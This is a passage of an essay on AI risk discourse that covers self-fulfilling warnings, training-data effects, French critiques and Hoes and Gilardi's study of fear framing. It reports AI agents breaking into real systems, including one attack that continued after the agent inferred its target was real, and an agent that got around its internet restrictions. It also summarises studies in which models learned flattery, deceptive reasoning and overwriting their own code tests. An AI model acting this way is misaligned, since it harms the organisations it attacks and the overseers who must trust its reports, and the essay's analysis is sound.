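China now plays a similar part in American arguments about AI, though Chinese AI exists and the German bomb did not. Stubbs (2026) reports in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, an article for the French magazine Causeur, that regulation didn't yet seem to be on the agenda despite the alarmed resignations, because the Americans thought slowing down would leave first place to the Chinese. This argument rests on the assumption that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI based in Sweden, challenges that assumption in an interview with Carnegie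 Council, saying that technology reflects deliberate human decisions and doesn't simply happen to us.

If Dignum is right, the belief that AI is inevitable works like the forecasts of the French Plan, in that each company invests because it expects the others to. People in this debate therefore already treat the technology, rather than the catastrophe, as a fixed part of the future.

### Stories that machines learn from

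The second way a warning might help bring about what it warns of is specific to AI. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The collection includes novels, articles and forum posts about machines that deceive and kill people. Some researchers worry that a model may learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to act.

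Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in January 2025. They trained some models on invented documents which said that Anthropic's AI often cheats on its tasks, and others on documents which said that it rarely does. None of the documents demonstrated how to cheat. The first group flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally overwrote the test meant to check their code. Further ordinary training removed the most serious behaviour, though smaller differences remained.

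Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some models were given extra synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, and others about AIs behaving well. The researchers then presented the models with scenarios and counted how often they chose the harmful option. The standard model, which had no extra documents, chose it in 45% of cases, and the model given good examples did so in 9%. Bad examples raised the rate, but by much less than good examples lowered it. Later training as an assistant reduced these effects without eliminating them.

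These experiments show that texts about AI can influence what a model does, but not that real warnings have made real systems dangerous. The researchers added large numbers of similar documents, while a book such as Yudkowsky and Soares's is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Their models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured whether they chose harmful answers, not whether they would do harm.

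Even if the effect turns out to be large, people needn't stop warning one another, because developers choose the training text and can leave out the most lurid material or add better examples. This remedy again resembles the Plan, in that an optimistic description helps bring about what it describes, but here nobody has to believe in a fixed future or anything else.

### Whether accidents convince people

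In Dupuy's theory, a threat moves people only if an accident remains part of the future. The accidents of 2026 are a rough test of a simpler idea, that people believe in a danger once something has visibly gone wrong. *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*, a column on Senioractu, a French website for older readers, lists them. On 18 June an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) forced its way into a portal of the public health insurer while collecting figures on Australian health spending. In July OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have been simulations. One model continued its attack after working out that the target was probably real. Meta and Google also acknowledged incidents.

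Much of this stayed secret at first. OpenAI took nearly three months to inform the Australian government. Google learned in late July that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but admitted it only in mid-September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. As with the false alarms of the Cold War, an accident can't frighten people who haven't heard about it, and the companies responsible partly control when others hear about it.

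The accidents changed OpenAI's behaviour, at least for a while. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI paused again, this time more broadly. Reuters reported at the end of the month that the company had also shelved the planned release of the next version. Two pauses within six weeks show that OpenAI takes the danger seriously but hasn't worked out how fast it can safely proceed.

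Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Some of the signatories had asked for more. Durano notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called on the American government to slow AI development.

The response has been mixed partly because the accidents support two opposite conclusions. Oimann, Chomanski, Prunkl and several co-authors (2025) examine the popular argument that people will have many checkpoints at which they can intervene before an AI becomes catastrophic. An optimist can say that people did intervene in July, when Hugging Face contained the attack. A pessimist can reply that the victim stopped the attack and disclosed it several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The pessimist's argument is stronger,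 because a developer can't rely on a checkpoint that depends on a stranger's alertness, and a more capable agent might choose a less alert victim.

Senioractu's columnist says these incidents mean the risk to humanity no longer interests only science-fiction fans, but admits he still can't join those who predict a terrible end. He sounds like Dupuy's typical citizen, who knows but doesn't believe, but he may also be weighing the evidence sensibly. The break-ins are strong evidence that companies can't yet reliably confine their agents, but much weaker evidence that an AI would kill everyone. A survey of the same people before and after July would better show whether the accidents changed minds.

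### Who benefits from the fear?

In France, many writers responded to the alarm of September 2026 by asking who benefited from it. NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in the magazine of the CGT trade union, describes the fear of extinction as a belief that research has repeatedly refuted and that lets the technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, had already observed that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its basic concepts are vague and partly because the excitement offers economic and political opportunities. La Vie des idées (2025) connects the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others warned of threatening "digital minds", with a mythology of machines that outgrow their makers. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon criticised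 that mythology in the 1960s.

The companies may well benefit from these warnings, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and rules that only large firms can afford to follow will keep smaller competitors out. But research hasn't refuted the risk in the way NVO claims, since the researchers in Grace's survey gave a median estimate of 5%. People at the companies also disagree about the risk. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, rejects the fear of extinction, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

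Some of the warners can also point to sacrifices they have made. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and NDTV reported that Coxon resigned before he could collect his shares. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end the main business of the companies they supposedly help. None of this proves them right, but it makes a commercial motive unlikely. Amodei's case is more doubtful, because he runs a company that would survive the slowdown he proposes. The details of his proposals are a better guide than his motives. Anthropic would benefit from a licence that only it and two rivals could obtain, but evaluators who can embarrass the company work against its interests.

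Other French critics object mainly that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Les Crises' *L'IA n'est pas une menace hypothétique. Nous y sommes déjà confrontés* (2026) argues that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, since the damage to society is already visible. Fourquet and Cattan (2026), in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, see the real danger in what AI is doing to democracy. Revue Politique et Parlementaire introduces an interview with Daniel Andler, a philosopher who worked with Dupuy at CREA, by saying that cries of alarm often hide more concrete dangers, such as lost jobs and surveillance.

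Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this claim in a 2025 study. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

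The strongest version of the distraction argument, that people have room for only one fear about AI, is probably false. But reading a few headlines is very different from living through months of alarm, and a citizen can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can debate them both. Critics could still be right that ministers and research funders neglect present harms, but they would need evidence about what governments debate and pay for.

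The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a different objection in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*. He thinks that autonomous entities made by humans already exist and cause the risks that people fear from AI, so he calls the fear of evil machines an anthropomorphic distraction. A large company, for example, is close to what Dupuy calls self-transcendence, since its members may all feel that competition forces them to do what none of them would choose. But it doesn't follow that people should worry less about AI, because a company that nobody fully controls is more worrying when it is building a machine that nobody fully controls, and so is the machine.

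Durano, a French philosopher writing for the Catholic website Aleteia, goes furthest. She says that extinction has already begun, so it isn't a risk. In her view, robots are meant to replace the children people no longer have, and AI is a symptom of a humanity that has given up on building a desirable future. Extinction hasn't literally begun, since the world's population is still growing. But she is asking what people want to save, as Dupuy does when he asks whether we would want to survive as the Easter Islanders did. People who warn only about the number of possible deaths don't answer that question, and neither do those who propose slowing down without saying what people should do with the time.
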